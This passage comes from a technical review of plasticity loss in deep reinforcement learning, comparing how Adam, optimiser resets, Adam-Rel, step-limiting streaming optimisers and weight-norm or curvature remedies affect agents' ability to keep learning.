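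Grieco and colleagues conclude that σ alone can fully explain why the remedies work. The imposed-σ experiment strongly supports this for the ant, because it changed σ without directly changing the weights. If units still died or weights still grew in those agents, neither did much harm. The conclusion is too strong for loss of plasticity in general, since the image classifiers lost plasticity and have no σ.

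It also raises doubts about whether the ant experiment measures plasticity. Grieco and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to reach targets, then locked its base joint. Agents that reset σ to 1 once but kept all their other weights had solved the new task after 100 iterations. Agents that continued with a small σ did much worse, and the difference also appeared on a real arm. The networks could evidently still learn, but the agents lacked varied experience.

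### Collapse in other PPO agents

The PPO agents in *No Representation, No Trust* (Moalla, Miele and colleagues, 2024) collapsed in almost the opposite way. The researchers trained them on six Atari games and four simulated robots, using both ReLU and tanh units for the robots. The rank of the policy network's features fell in five of the six games and in seven of the eight combinations of robot and unit type. Performance collapsed in three games and on three robots.

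In the collapse that Moalla and colleagues examined most closely, the policy had become more random. Nearly all the units in the last hidden layer were dead, so the output depended only on its constant bias terms, and the agent chose from the same broad spread of actions in every situation. More exploration would not help such an agent. They also trained saved copies of the networks to match random targets, a test that the ant experiment lacked. The policy network got worse at this, and its error rose sharply at around the time its rank collapsed, so these agents did lose plasticity.

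PPO's safeguard against large policy changes works separately on each example. Once an update has raised or lowered an action's probability by more than a set proportion, that example stops contributing to the gradient. But nothing moves the probability back, and updates for other examples can push it further. Moalla and colleagues argue that the safeguard fails as the rank collapses. If the network represents different situations almost identically, an update meant for one changes the policy in all of them.

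Moalla and colleagues note that earlier work had diagnosed the collapse only as a fall in performance or as a problem with Adam. In their experiments on rank, they kept the step size constant and varied the number of passes over each batch of experience. More passes made the rank fall sooner, while fewer passes delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. The amount of optimisation per batch therefore matters, but the experiments don't show whether different decay rates would have prevented the damage. The researchers also reduced the collapse by penalising changes in the inputs to the policy network's units, which targets the network's features rather than Adam.

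*Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) prevents the collapse by limiting the size of the weights while training with Adam. Without the limit, performance fell gradually on several simulated robots, and each round of updates moved the policy further from the previous one. Performance kept improving when the weights were limited, and the policy changed little per round. On some other robots, PPO with Adam did not collapse even without the limit.

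PPO agents can lose plasticity without policy collapse. Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to collect jewels in small mazes. After each of ten rounds, they shuffled the agent's view, replaced the 100 mazes with new ones, or added new mazes to the old. Agents with shuffled views or replacement mazes did worse than agents that started each round with fresh weights, even though the replacement mazes came from the same distribution as the originals. Juliani and Ash saw no policy collapse in longer runs with unchanged mazes, so they attribute the later decline to loss of plasticity.

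Agents with larger weights and more dead units had lost more plasticity. The workshop paper on policy collapse had attributed the problem to the size of the weight changes between updates, but this had no significant linear relationship with plasticity loss here. However, the agents used different remedies with the same Adam decay rates, and the comparison might miss an occasional huge update. Juliani and Ash suggest that the workshop paper's version of Adam could help on their tasks, but they did not test it.

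The most effective remedy in their mazes was layer normalisation combined with a gentle form of Shrink and Perturb, applied at every update. CReLUs and resetting the last layer had helped agents with replay buffers but did not reliably help here. A PPO agent keeps no such store of old experience for retraining a layer after a reset.

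## Changing targets in Atari: clearing or correcting Adam's memory

Matching Adam's decay rates changes every step of training. Two studies of Atari agents instead kept the usual rates and intervened only when the targets changed. One recommends clearing Adam's running averages at that point, but the other found that clearing them does harm.

### Clearing the averages

A DQN-type agent makes K updates towards fixed targets between refreshes of the target network. Asadi, Fakoor and Sabach (2023), in *Resetting the Optimizer in Deep RL*, treat each interval as a separate regression problem. Adam normally starts a new problem with the m and v left over from the last one. Asadi and colleagues set m, v and the step counter to zero at every refresh and left the network's weights alone. This adds no computation, and Adam's bias correction handles the zeroed averages as it does at the start of training.

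They tested resetting Adam's memory in Rainbow on 12 randomly chosen games with ten random seeds. At the default K of 8,000, resets often improved the score. They then tried other values of K while keeping the total number of updates the same. Resets raised the median score at every value except K = 1, where Adam has only one gradient to use and so moves every weight by α, whether its gradient is large or tiny.

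Rainbow scored about the same at every K without resets, but with resets it did best at values well below 8,000. Asadi and colleagues explain that the agent no longer wastes updates unlearning old averages, so it can solve each problem sooner and move on to the next.

Asadi and colleagues compared ordinary Rainbow at K = 8,000 with two resetting agents on the full set of 55 games. One resetting agent used Adam at K = 1,000, and the other used Rectified Adam at K = 4,000. Rectified Adam is a variant that takes smaller steps while v is still based on few gradients. Both resetting agents had higher mean and median scores than ordinary Rainbow over ten seeds. They had a small advantage because K had been chosen using 12 of the same games. But K made little difference to ordinary Rainbow, so this probably doesn't explain the result.

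Resets also helped Rainbow when it was trained with RMSProp, although its scores were lower than with Adam. They helped only slightly with SAC, whose target network changes a little at every update, so there is no obvious time to reset.

The best K may change during training. Weissmann, Aach and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning* that, with SGD and a table of values instead of a network, K should grow as learning proceeds.

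### Are the old averages useless?

Asadi and colleagues argue that gradients from old targets contaminate Adam's averages, an idea that Bengio, Pineau and Precup proposed in 2021. As evidence, they measured the cosine between m and the current gradient, which is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. The cosine averaged 0.389 over the 12 games just before a refresh and −0.002 just after.

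This looks like a complete break, but noise could produce much of it. If successive gradients were equally long and had nothing in common, the cosine between m and the newest gradient in it would still be

√(1 − β1²) = 0.44

because m contains that gradient. The value of −0.002 must come from an m that did not yet contain the new gradient. If the value of 0.389 comes from an m that did, the cosine would have dropped even without a change of targets. The description of the measurement leaves this open. Repeating it in the middle of an interval would settle the matter.

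Old gradients also fade from m much sooner than from v, so they can distort m for only a small part of an interval of thousands of updates. Consistent with this, Rainbow did not benefit when Asadi and colleagues cleared only m, but it improved a lot when they cleared only v. Clearing both worked best. The cosine concerns m, which mattered less than v in these experiments.

Two other results suggest that resets do more than remove old information. Asadi and colleagues also reset Adam at random moments, on average once per interval, and this helped, though less than resetting at each refresh. Resets also improved RMSProp, even though its decay rate was 0.9 and the old targets would have faded from v within a few dozen updates anyway. RMSProp has no bias correction, so its first step after a reset is about 3.2α, and some of the improvement may have come from these longer steps.

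### Resetting only the step counter

Ellis and colleagues suspected that full resets discard useful information. Their optimiser, Adam-Rel, keeps m and v and adds one line to Adam, which runs whenever the targets change:

t ← 0

For PPO, this happens each time the agent starts training on a new batch of experience. After n further updates, the bias correction multiplies Adam's step by

√(1 − β2ⁿ) / (1 − β1ⁿ)

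As in the experiment with random labels, Adam's uncorrected step is α(1 − β1ⁿ) / √(1 − β2ⁿ) on the nth step after a very large jump in the gradient. Adam-Rel's bias correction cancels both factors, so its step is exactly α. The table gives the size of Adam-Rel's steps as a multiple of α for a steady gradient at the default decay rates.

| Updates since the reset | No jump | Tenfold jump | Very large jump |
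|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 1 |
| 12 | 0.15 | 0.77 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.31 | 0.96 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1 |

If the gradient doesn't jump, Adam-Rel acts as a learning-rate schedule. The PPO agents on Atari made 16 updates per batch, so their steps mostly shrank within each batch. DQN makes many more updates between refreshes, so its steps shrink briefly and then grow for most of the interval, as in a learning-rate warm-up. *Adam Simplified* (2025) likewise describes bias correction in ordinary training as an implicit learning-rate schedule.

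In Craftax-Classic, the gradient of agents trained with Adam-Rel rose by only about 45% at the start of each batch. This is much closer to the "no jump" column than to the others, so the schedule may matter more in Craftax-Classic than the protection against oversized steps.

Adam-Rel depends on unequal decay rates. If both rates are 0.9 and the gradient hasn't changed, resetting the counter lengthens the next step by a factor of 3.2 instead of shortening it.

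Each weight can also have its own step counter. *Memory-Efficient LLM Training with Dynamic Sparsity* (2026) applies this to language models whose training removes some weights and regrows others. Each regrown weight gets its own counter, which limits its first step to α.

### Adam-Rel's results

Ellis and colleagues trained DQN for 40 million frames on Atari-10, a set of ten games chosen to predict the median score on the whole Atari suite. Adam-Rel reached 65.7% of human performance, compared with 28.8% for Adam and 23.5% for full resets. They tuned the step size separately for each method.

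Ellis and colleagues tested PPO on 55 of the 57 games in the Atari-57 suite, leaving out two on which every method scored zero. Adam-Rel beat Adam on 33. If the two were equally good, a result at least this favourable would occur by chance about 9% of the time, so the count alone is weak evidence. The size of the gains is more persuasive, since at the 75th percentile of scores Adam-Rel reached 338% of human performance and Adam 220%. Full resets did significant harm. Equal decay rates did not improve on default Adam, but they were tested with only three seeds.

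The pattern was similar in Craftax-Classic, where PPO agents trained for a billion steps with eight seeds. Full resets did far worse than the other methods on every measure. Adam with equal decay rates did worse than Adam-Rel and did not differ significantly from default Adam. Adam-Rel clearly outperformed default Adam on the two hardest achievements, collecting diamonds and eating a plant.

Using equal decay rates for Adam's two averages had helped the simulated ant a great deal, but it did so by delaying a collapse. It may help little where default Adam doesn't collapse.

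In the PPO comparison, Adam-Rel differs from Adam by more than the one added line. On Atari, it ran with a step size of 0.002, eight times Adam's, and a limit on gradient length ten times as high. When the gradient doesn't jump, Adam-Rel's correction averages about 0.18 over 16 updates, which the larger step size roughly offsets. The two then differ mainly in how their steps are distributed, with Adam-Rel taking longer ones at the start of each batch.

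### Why the two studies disagree

Asadi and colleagues' main evidence comes from Rainbow, an agent that Ellis and colleagues did not test. Asadi and colleagues also report an improvement for DQN, but Ellis and colleagues describe that result as roughly level with ordinary Adam.

To test whether the choice of games was responsible, Ellis and colleagues ran DQN on the original 12 games. Full resets again did clearly worse than Adam. Adam-Rel beat Adam on the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the scores, but not on the median. They then compared their scores for full resets with scores they read off Asadi and colleagues' graphs at 40 million frames, on a scale where 1 is human performance.

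| DQN with full resets | Mean | Interquartile mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asadi and colleagues, K = 1,000 | 1.11 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Asadi and colleagues, K = 8,000 | 1.54 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Ellis and colleagues, K = 1,000 | 1.81 | 0.66 | 0.43 |

A column heading in the comparison labels the scores in the last row "Adam-Rel", but the accompanying text treats them as full resets. If the text is right, Ellis and colleagues' version of the method worked at least as well as the original at the same K. The conflict then comes largely from ordinary Adam, which did much better in their experiments than in Asadi and colleagues', leaving less room for resets to improve on it. Ellis and colleagues had tuned Adam's step size and used different Atari settings.

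The number of updates between resets probably matters too. Ellis and colleagues' DQN refreshed its target every 1,000 steps but trained only on every fourth step, so it made 250 updates per interval. Their PPO agents on Atari made only 16. Just after a full reset, m and v are based on very few gradients, so the first step moves every weight by α, even if its gradient is pure noise. With a full history, Adam would typically move a weight with such a gradient by about 0.23α. Ellis and colleagues cite the short intervals as a reason full resets did especially badly with PPO.

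The step size may have made this worse on Atari. The settings there for PPO with full resets include Adam-Rel's α of 0.002, but full resets don't shorten the steps as Adam-Rel does. Step size can't be the whole explanation, because full resets failed in Craftax-Classic even with the same step size as Adam.

Ellis and colleagues conclude that their results contradict the contamination hypothesis, because Adam-Rel keeps the old averages and does better than clearing them. But Adam-Rel weakens the old averages' influence. For example, when a weight's gradient reverses, Adam-Rel's shorter steps cut the movement in the wrong direction from about 2.4α to about 0.6α. So the old averages may still do some harm, even if clearing them is often more harmful.

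### A later test of resets

Periodic resets did better than ordinary Adam in *AdamO* (Qiao, Yue and colleagues, 2026). The agents learned from a fixed set of past experience, without acting in the environment. Qiao and colleagues changed only the optimiser of the value networks and trained with TD3+BC and IQL, using three to five seeds. In the table, 0 is random play and 100 is expert performance.

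| Algorithm and tasks | SGD | Adam | Adam with resets | AdamO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC, locomotion | 17.8 | 29.6 | 34.8 | 66.1 |
| TD3+BC, mazes | 18.0 | 19.9 | 27.0 | 41.6 |
| TD3+BC, robotic hand | 34.4 | 37.1 | 52.7 | 93.4 |
| IQL, locomotion | 37.7 | 47.3 | 50.0 | 53.6 |
| IQL, mazes | 40.6 | 48.1 | 51.2 | 54.6 |
| IQL, robotic hand | 12.0 | 16.5 | 20.0 | 24.8 |

Qiao and colleagues' own optimiser, AdamO, adds a correction that keeps the rows or columns of each weight matrix close to perpendicular. With TD3+BC, it improved the scores far more than resets did, which suggests that old averages were not the main problem there. SGD came last throughout, so replacing Adam with it would not have helped these agents, at least at the step size used. Qiao and colleagues did not test Adam-Rel.

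### Game scores and plasticity

In Craftax-Classic, PPO agents trained with Adam-Rel learn the hardest achievements late in training, which Ellis and colleagues suggest is a sign of improved plasticity. But a better score late in training can also come from a better learning-rate schedule or from finding useful experience earlier. Neither Ellis and colleagues nor Asadi and colleagues measured how well the trained networks could fit new targets. Lyle and colleagues did measure this, using random-target probes, and found that resetting only the optimiser did not help.

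One could test whether Adam-Rel or full resets of Adam's memory preserve plasticity in the weights, or only improve the agents' training, by taking networks trained with each method and with plain Adam and probing each network with a fresh optimiser.

In *Matched Specialization, Different Adaptation*, Takahashi, Hiwa and Hiroyasu (2026) ran a test of this kind on a much smaller problem. They trained small networks with Adam to compress two noisy signals into two numbers and reconstruct both. Two training histories produced two groups of networks with about the same accuracy on each signal, and both groups reconstructed the same signal better. They then trained both groups for ten updates with the emphasis on the other signal and measured how far the balance of accuracy shifted.

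One group shifted 0.197 further than the other on an index that runs from −1 to 1. Exchanging v between paired networks reversed the difference to −0.127, while exchanging m hardly changed it. This agrees with Asadi and colleagues' finding that v matters more than m. Clearing Adam's memory almost removed the difference, so most of it had come from the optimiser, not the weights.

The difference was also temporary. Even with Adam's memory intact, the two groups reached similar relative accuracy after 500 updates. But when Takahashi and colleagues made the initial training three times as long, a larger difference remained after a reset. Clearing the averages can't remove this remaining difference, because it comes from the weights.

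## Learning from one experience at a time: Adam in streaming reinforcement learning

The agents that reset or corrected Adam's stored state trained on batches of experience. In streaming reinforcement learning, an agent updates its networks after every step and then discards that step's data. It has no replay buffer and never averages gradients over a batch. This suits devices with little memory, and the agent never trains on out-of-date experience.

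Batches and replay buffers protect the optimiser from noise and sudden change. Averaging 256 independent gradients makes their noise a sixteenth as large. Ten thousand steps after the environment changes, only 1% of a buffer of a million experiences comes from the changed environment, so the training data changes gradually. Without batches or buffers, the gradient can change completely from one update to the next. *Squeezing More from the Stream* (2026) identifies unstable updates and the large amount of experience needed as weaknesses of streaming learning.

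### The stream barrier

Elsayed, Lupu and colleagues (2024), in *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works*, set out to make deep networks learn reliably this way. In a 2026 revision, they first measured how badly standard algorithms do without their buffers. They cut the buffers of DQN, SAC and PPO to a single experience and tried 30 settings for each algorithm, including values for Adam's step size, decay rates and ε. They then used the best setting for each task. They did the same for two older algorithms that use plain SGD: Q-learning and an actor–critic method, which trains a policy with the help of a value function.

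The table compares these with two of their own algorithms, Stream-SARSA and Stream-RAC, which limit the size of each update. A score of 0 means random play or worse, and 1 means the best result any method in the comparison achieved on that task.

| Tasks | Algorithm | Optimiser | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 Atari games | DQN | Adam | below 0.001 |
| 58 Atari games | Q-learning | SGD | 0.148 |
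| 58 Atari games | Stream-SARSA | step-limiting | 0.975 |
| 50 control tasks | SAC | Adam | 0.044 |
| 50 control tasks | PPO | Adam | 0.072 |
| 50 control tasks | Actor–critic | SGD | 0.003 |
| 50 control tasks | Stream-RAC | step-limiting | 0.519 |

DQN scored 0.662 with a buffer of a million experiences. Elsayed and colleagues call the failure without buffers the "stream barrier". Adam can't be its only cause, because the algorithms that used SGD failed too. The actor–critic method diverged on 35 of the 50 control tasks.

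### Limiting each step

Their algorithms rescale inputs and rewards using running statistics, apply layer normalisation, and start with most weights at zero, so that learning about one input disturbs fewer of the others. They also limit each update, which the 2024 version did with an optimiser called Overshooting-bounded Gradient Descent (ObGD).

ObGD works with two quantities. The temporal-difference error δ is the target r + γV(s′) minus the current estimate V(s). The eligibility trace z is a fading sum of past gradients, which lets a reward change the estimates for the situations that led up to it:

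z ← γλz + ∇V(s)

With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.8, a gradient from ten steps ago still has about 10% of its original weight. The ordinary update adds αδz to the weights. A surprising reward makes δ large and a run of similar gradients makes z large, so their product can be enormous. ObGD therefore replaces α with

α / max(1, ακ · max(1, |δ|) · ‖z‖₁)

Here ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in the trace, and κ sets how strict the limit is. Suppose α = 1, κ = 2, δ = 5 and ‖z‖₁ = 1,000. The ordinary update would change the weights by a total of 5,000. ObGD cuts the step size to 0.0001 and the total change to 0.5, which is 1/κ, the largest total change it allows in any update.

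This limit has a drawback. All the weights share the same total, so each one moves less in a larger network. In the revision, Elsayed and colleagues replaced ObGD with an optimiser that treats each weight separately. With u = δz, it computes

v ← max(βv, |u|); then w ← w + αu / (v + ε)

Like Adam, it divides each weight's update by a record of the size of that weight's past updates. But its record is a running maximum, which rises immediately to match a larger value, so v is never smaller than |u| and no step exceeds α. RMSProp with a decay rate of 0.999 can take a step of 31.6α after a long run of small gradients. Kingma and Ba's original Adam paper includes a variant, AdaMax, that also uses a running maximum. Elsayed and colleagues calculate that, late in training, AdaMax's steps can't exceed about 1.009α with decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999. An optimiser can therefore scale each weight's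 update separately without taking oversized steps.

The running maximum has its own drawback, which is that it falls very slowly. With β = 0.99995, a single update ten times the usual size would cut a weight's later steps to a tenth of α, and they would take about 46,000 updates to recover.

Elsayed and colleagues also removed the components of the revised method one at a time. Performance on a simulated ant collapsed without the step-limiting optimiser. Removing most of the other components made little difference to the final score in the Atari game Enduro, but layer normalisation and input scaling were critical on a simulated humanoid.

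These tests don't cover ObGD, and none of the versions tested used Adam. The tests also probably make limiting the step look more useful than it is, because the version without the limit used plain SGD with the same α, which then multiplied raw updates instead of rescaled ones. SGD might have done better with its own step size.

### Adam with a bounded gradient

*Revisiting Adam for Streaming Reinforcement Learning* (Gogianu, Luțu and Pascanu, 2026) reaches a much more favourable conclusion about Adam. It finds that established algorithms such as DQN and C51 perform well on a stream. It argues that good performance depends on a bounded derivative of the objective and on adjusting weight updates for variance, which Adam does by dividing by √v̂.

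C51 is an example of an algorithm whose loss has a bounded derivative. It predicts a probability for each of 51 possible returns instead of a single value. The network's outputs are converted to probabilities, and the derivative of the loss with respect to each output is the predicted probability minus the target probability, so it always lies between −1 and 1. With a squared-error loss, the derivative is proportional to the error, so an error of 100 produces a derivative 100 times as large as an error of 1 does.

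A bounded derivative makes the large jumps that lead to oversized Adam steps less likely, but they can still occur when a confident prediction turns out to be wrong, for example after the random labels are redrawn.

On 55 Atari games, C51 was competitive with Stream-Q, Elsayed and colleagues' version of Q-learning. Gogianu and colleagues then combined eligibility traces with variance-adjusted updates to make Adaptive Q(λ). It scored nearly twice the human baseline and beat existing methods on every performance measure they used.

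It is not clear why DQN did well in this study and so badly in the other. The loss may be part of the explanation, because when DQN uses an unclipped squared error, the derivative of its loss is unbounded. The choice of ε may also contribute. Elsayed and colleagues drew most of their ε values for DQN from the range 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁶, which is too small to restrain Adam's steps unless the gradients are tiny.

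### A robot that has to adapt

Both groups mainly trained new networks on fixed tasks. In *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning*, Vitchutripop, Quarles and colleagues (2026) tested whether a trained network could adapt to a sudden change. They used batch PPO to teach a simulated four-legged robot to walk to a goal, then switched to streaming. After 500,000 steps under familiar conditions, they disabled a leg, moved the goals to one side or made the floor slippery, and let the robot learn for another 1.5 million steps.

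They compared Adam, ObGD and Adaptive ObGD. Adaptive ObGD divides the trace by √(v + ε), as RMSProp does with the gradient, and then limits the total change in the weights. The table gives the highest success rate after the change, with the average in brackets, as percentages over five runs.

| Method | Broken leg | Goal shift | Slippery floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 6.0 | 0 | 0 |
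| Adam | 18.8 (8.0) | 10.8 (2.6) | 3.2 (0.3) |
| ObGD | 93.6 (64.4) | 80.8 (30.6) | 42.0 (11.3) |
| Adaptive ObGD | 96.8 (74.7) | 65.6 (18.1) | 36.8 (9.7) |
| Adaptive ObGD with continual backpropagation | 92.0 (69.7) | 60.4 (24.6) | 34.4 (14.7) |
| Adaptive ObGD with layer normalisation | 86.4 (53.8) | 84.8 (43.6) | 67.6 (27.8) |
| Batch PPO | 41.2 (11.1) | 6.0 (0.8) | 0.4 (0.0) |

Adaptive ObGD was steadier than ObGD in all three cases. With the broken leg, its success rate changed by an average of 6.7 percentage points from one test to the next, compared with 12.4 for ObGD. Adam's success rate varied least, but only because it stayed close to zero.

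Layer normalisation helped a lot with the new goals and the slippery floor, but not with the broken leg. Part of the difference may come from the starting point, because the network with layer normalisation was pretrained separately. Continual backpropagation raised the average success rate in the same two cases. The robot using it recovered first after the goals moved, although its performance had deteriorated most while the goals were still familiar.

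The gap between Adam and the other optimisers is large, but Vitchutripop and colleagues changed more than the optimiser. The ObGD agents, unlike the Adam agent, used eligibility traces. They also tuned Adam until it no longer collapsed during the familiar period. This favours small steps, which may have been too small for the robot to relearn in time. The slippery floor is also hard to interpret, because they give its friction coefficient as −1.8, and real friction can't be negative.

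The step-limiting optimisers did less well when a robot arm had to push a cube to a new position. The success rate peaked at between 40% and 78%, depending on the method, then fell to around 20% for all of them. A humanoid with impaired joints succeeded in moving a box at most 25% of the time. Vitchutripop and colleagues did not test Adam on these tasks.

### Choosing a step by its effect

ObGD and Adam both measure a step by how far the weights move. Sharifnassab, Elsayed and colleagues (2026), in *Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning*, instead decide how far the prediction should move and work out the step size from that. For a value estimate, the aim is to remove a fixed fraction η of the error. A small step of αδ∇V changes the estimate by about αδ‖∇V‖², so the required step size is

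α = η / ‖∇V‖²

Suppose the estimate is 10, the target is 14 and η is 0.25, so the update should raise the estimate by 1, to 11. If ‖∇V‖² is 500, α is 0.0005. If the network later becomes ten times as sensitive to its weights, ‖∇V‖² rises to 50,000 and α falls to 0.000005, but the estimate still moves by 1. Adam makes no such adjustment, so the same step in the weights would change the estimate by ten times as much.

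The full method also scales each weight separately, using a running average v of squared gradients. Without eligibility traces, the step size becomes

α = η / Σ(gᵢ² / √vᵢ)

where gᵢ is the gradient of the estimate with respect to weight i. This v does not include the error δ, so a sudden rise in the error can't leave it out of date. If the gradients themselves jump and every vᵢ is 100 times too small, dividing by √vᵢ makes the update ten times too large, but α also becomes ten times smaller, which cancels the mistake. An out-of-date v can still distort the balance between weights.

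For the policy, Sharifnassab and colleagues make the change in the log-probability of the chosen action proportional to how much better or worse the action turned out than expected, relative to the usual size of such differences. This change has no strict upper limit.

Their agent scored 5,513 on the ant and 6,227 on the humanoid, while Stream-AC, the actor–critic algorithm with ObGD, scored 4,898 and 4,920. The difference was far larger without reward scaling, with scores of 5,423 and 558 on the ant. ObGD probably depends on scaled rewards because it caps the total change in the weights, no matter how large the values it has to learn.

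In tests of the method without traces on three robots, about 98% of changes in the value estimate were between 88% and 107% of the intended size. The agent remained competitive without the per-weight scaling, although the scaling improved its results. A small gradient can still produce a large step that disturbs predictions for other situations. Learning was also unstable for many random seeds on one set of control tasks until η was reduced.

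### The second moment, step size and plasticity

Dividing by the second moment is unlikely to be the main problem. Adaptive ObGD and intentional updates do it and learn well, as does C51 in the experiments by Gogianu and colleagues. But it doesn't seem essential, since ObGD works without it.

Controlling the effect of each surprising experience seems to matter more. Adam limits the step for each weight, but the total grows with the size of the network. With α = 0.0001 and 200,000 weights, an ordinary step of α per weight adds up to a total change of 20, whereas ObGD with κ = 2 would allow 0.5. A batch makes such steps less dangerous because its average gradient is more likely to point in a useful direction.

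Most of this evidence concerns stability, not plasticity. The networks that hit the stream barrier failed from the start, so they can't have lost an ability to learn. The experiment with the four-legged robot is a closer test of plasticity, but Vitchutripop and colleagues did not compare the robot's network with a fresh one on the same new targets, so Adam's poor result could come from damaged weights, small steps or unstable learning.

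Elsayed and colleagues ran a longer test on the simulated ant, switching the floor between high and low friction every 2 million steps. On its fifth visit to each floor, the revised Stream-AC earned about 850 more reward on the rough floor and 1,000 more on the slippery one than on its first visit. SAC collapsed after the first switch, and PPO did not show the same improvement. Elsayed and colleagues consider loss of plasticity a possible explanation for PPO's results but say that the reward curves can't establish it. Stream-AC evidently kept learning, but the test reused the same two floors, so it may have retained part of each gait instead of learning it again.

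## Growing and ill-conditioned weights: Adam compared with Muon and other optimisers

Oversized updates can ruin a network quickly, but plasticity can also fade slowly, without any jump in the gradient. The weights can grow until an ordinary step hardly changes them. The weight matrices or the loss curvature can also become so ill-conditioned that the network learns quickly in only a few directions.

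### When weights outgrow the step size

If a normalisation layer rescales a layer's outputs, that layer is scale-invariant: doubling all of its weights does not change the normalised outputs, because the normalisation cancels the factor of two. Doubling the weights does halve the gradient, however, because a step of a given length now changes the direction of the weights only half as much.

Suppose the weights have a norm (overall length) of 10 and the gradient has a norm of 1. With a step size of 0.1, SGD takes a step of length 0.1, and Adam's step has the same length.

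| | Norm 10 | Norm 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 1 | 0.5 |
| SGD step | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| SGD step relative to the weights | 1% | 0.25% |
| Adam step | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Adam step relative to the weights | 1% | 0.5% |

*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* gives the effective learning rate as α/‖θ‖² for gradient descent and α/‖θ‖ for Adam and RMSProp. Doubling the weight norm therefore cuts the effective learning rate to a quarter with SGD and to a half with Adam.

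This seems to favour Adam, but Adam's weights also grow faster. In a scale-invariant layer, the gradient is perpendicular to the weights, and a perpendicular step always increases their norm. A step of length 1 increases a norm of 10 to √101. SGD's steps shrink as the norm rises, which slows the growth, whereas Adam's steps keep their length. If Adam's steps are also roughly perpendicular to the weights, and the gradient's size changes only with the weight norm, the effective learning rate eventually falls in proportion to 1/√t with either optimiser, where t is the number of steps.

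Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning*, warn that this hidden decay can bring learning almost to a halt while the data are still changing. Their remedy, Normalize-and-Project, adds normalisation layers and returns each weight matrix to its initial norm after the optimiser's update u:

W̃ = W + αu; then W ← W̃ · ‖W₀‖ / ‖W̃‖

The effective learning rate then changes only when the user changes α. This made networks more robust on artificial tests of plasticity and on Atari games, whether they trained on a single game or on several in sequence.

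Developers often lower α during training, so a network may still learn too slowly when new data arrive. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* therefore combines projection with re-warming, which means raising α again. In one experiment, convolutional networks trained for 70 epochs on 10%, 50% or all of CIFAR-10, then for another 70 on all of it. With projection and a second learning-rate cycle, they reached the same final accuracy whatever share they had started with. Without projection, the second cycle changed the networks' features less and left a gap in accuracy, even though the updates were about as large. A statistical test that detects changes in the loss can trigger re-warming, so the user doesn't need to know when the data change.

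The same work also tested whether the norm itself matters or only the effective learning rate. A small transformer learned to add numbers modulo 117 from a fifth of all possible pairs. Such networks usually memorise their training pairs within 1,000 steps but may take far longer to get unseen pairs right. When the experimenters used projection to hold the norm roughly constant, networks with a high enough step size generalised quickly, so the norm didn't have to fall. But projection failed completely once they added layer normalisation, which made the inputs to the attention mechanism too large, and the projected weights couldn't shrink to compensate. The network generalised only after they applied weight decay to the normalisation's scale parameters.

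### Fewer directions of curvature

Weight growth can't explain every case. In *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (2023), Lewandowski, Tanaka and colleagues trained fully connected networks on 1,280 MNIST digits and reshuffled the labels every 200 epochs. The networks with ReLU units lost plasticity even though their weights stopped growing. Those without an activation function stayed plastic while their weights kept growing.

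Lewandowski and colleagues propose instead that networks lose plasticity when the loss surface curves in fewer directions. They estimated the effective rank of the Hessian at the start of each task from the gradients of individual examples. On four benchmarks, including Continual ImageNet, this rank fell when plasticity fell and otherwise stayed fairly constant. Making networks wider or deeper only delayed the decline.

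Their remedy resembles L2 Init, which pulls each weight towards its own initial value, but it sorts the current and initial weights of each layer before comparing them:

penalty = Σᵢ (θ₍ᵢ₎ − θ₀₍ᵢ₎)²

Here θ₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest current weight and θ₀₍ᵢ₎ the i-th smallest initial one. The penalty stays small as long as the overall distribution of weights stays close to the original, even if individual weights swap values. It preserved curvature and gave the lowest error on random CIFAR-10 labels and Continual ImageNet. All the networks were trained with Adam at its default settings, so we can't tell from these experiments whether curvature disappears faster under Adam than under SGD. Lewandowski and colleagues also don't establish why it disappears.

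Prakash and colleagues explain why a network with little curvature learns slowly. In a linearised network, K steps of gradient descent multiply the error along a direction with curvature λ by

(1 − αλ)^K

With a step size of α = 0.01 and K = 1,000 steps, the error along a direction with curvature 1 falls to 0.004% of its initial size, while the error along a direction with curvature 0.01 falls only to 90%. For the error along a direction to shrink to a fraction γ within K steps, the curvature must be at least about −ln γ / (αK), which is 0.69 here for γ = 0.001. A network can learn a new task within K steps only if nearly all of its initial error lies in directions that meet this threshold.

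They also proved that permuting pixels doesn't change the geometry of an infinitely wide network of this kind, so they attribute any collapse of curvature on permuted digits to earlier training.

Their remedy, L2-ER, combines L2 regularisation with a reward for features of high effective rank:

loss = training loss + λ‖θ‖² − β · erank(C)

λ is now the strength of the L2 penalty, and C sums the average of aaᵀ over all layers, where a is the vector of a layer's inputs. Prakash and colleagues compared it with other remedies on permuted digits, Continual ImageNet, class-incremental CIFAR-100 and the simulated ant.

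| Method | Lost plasticity on |
|---|---|
| L2 regularisation | Continual ImageNet |
| Effective-rank reward alone | all four |
| Continual backpropagation | CIFAR-100 |
| Layer normalisation with L2 | permuted digits |
| Spectral regularisation | CIFAR-100 |
| L2-ER | none |

Two of these failures conflict with the results of Dohare and colleagues, who kept plasticity with L2 regularisation on Continual ImageNet and with continual backpropagation on CIFAR-100. Whether a remedy works evidently depends on details of the training set-up. The failure of the rank reward when used alone agrees with the results of Lewandowski and colleagues, who kept feature rank high with a penalty and still saw plasticity fall.

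### Can these measures predict plasticity?

In *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) asked whether such measurements can predict how well a network will learn a given task. They defined trainability as the proportion of the loss that k steps of SGD remove.

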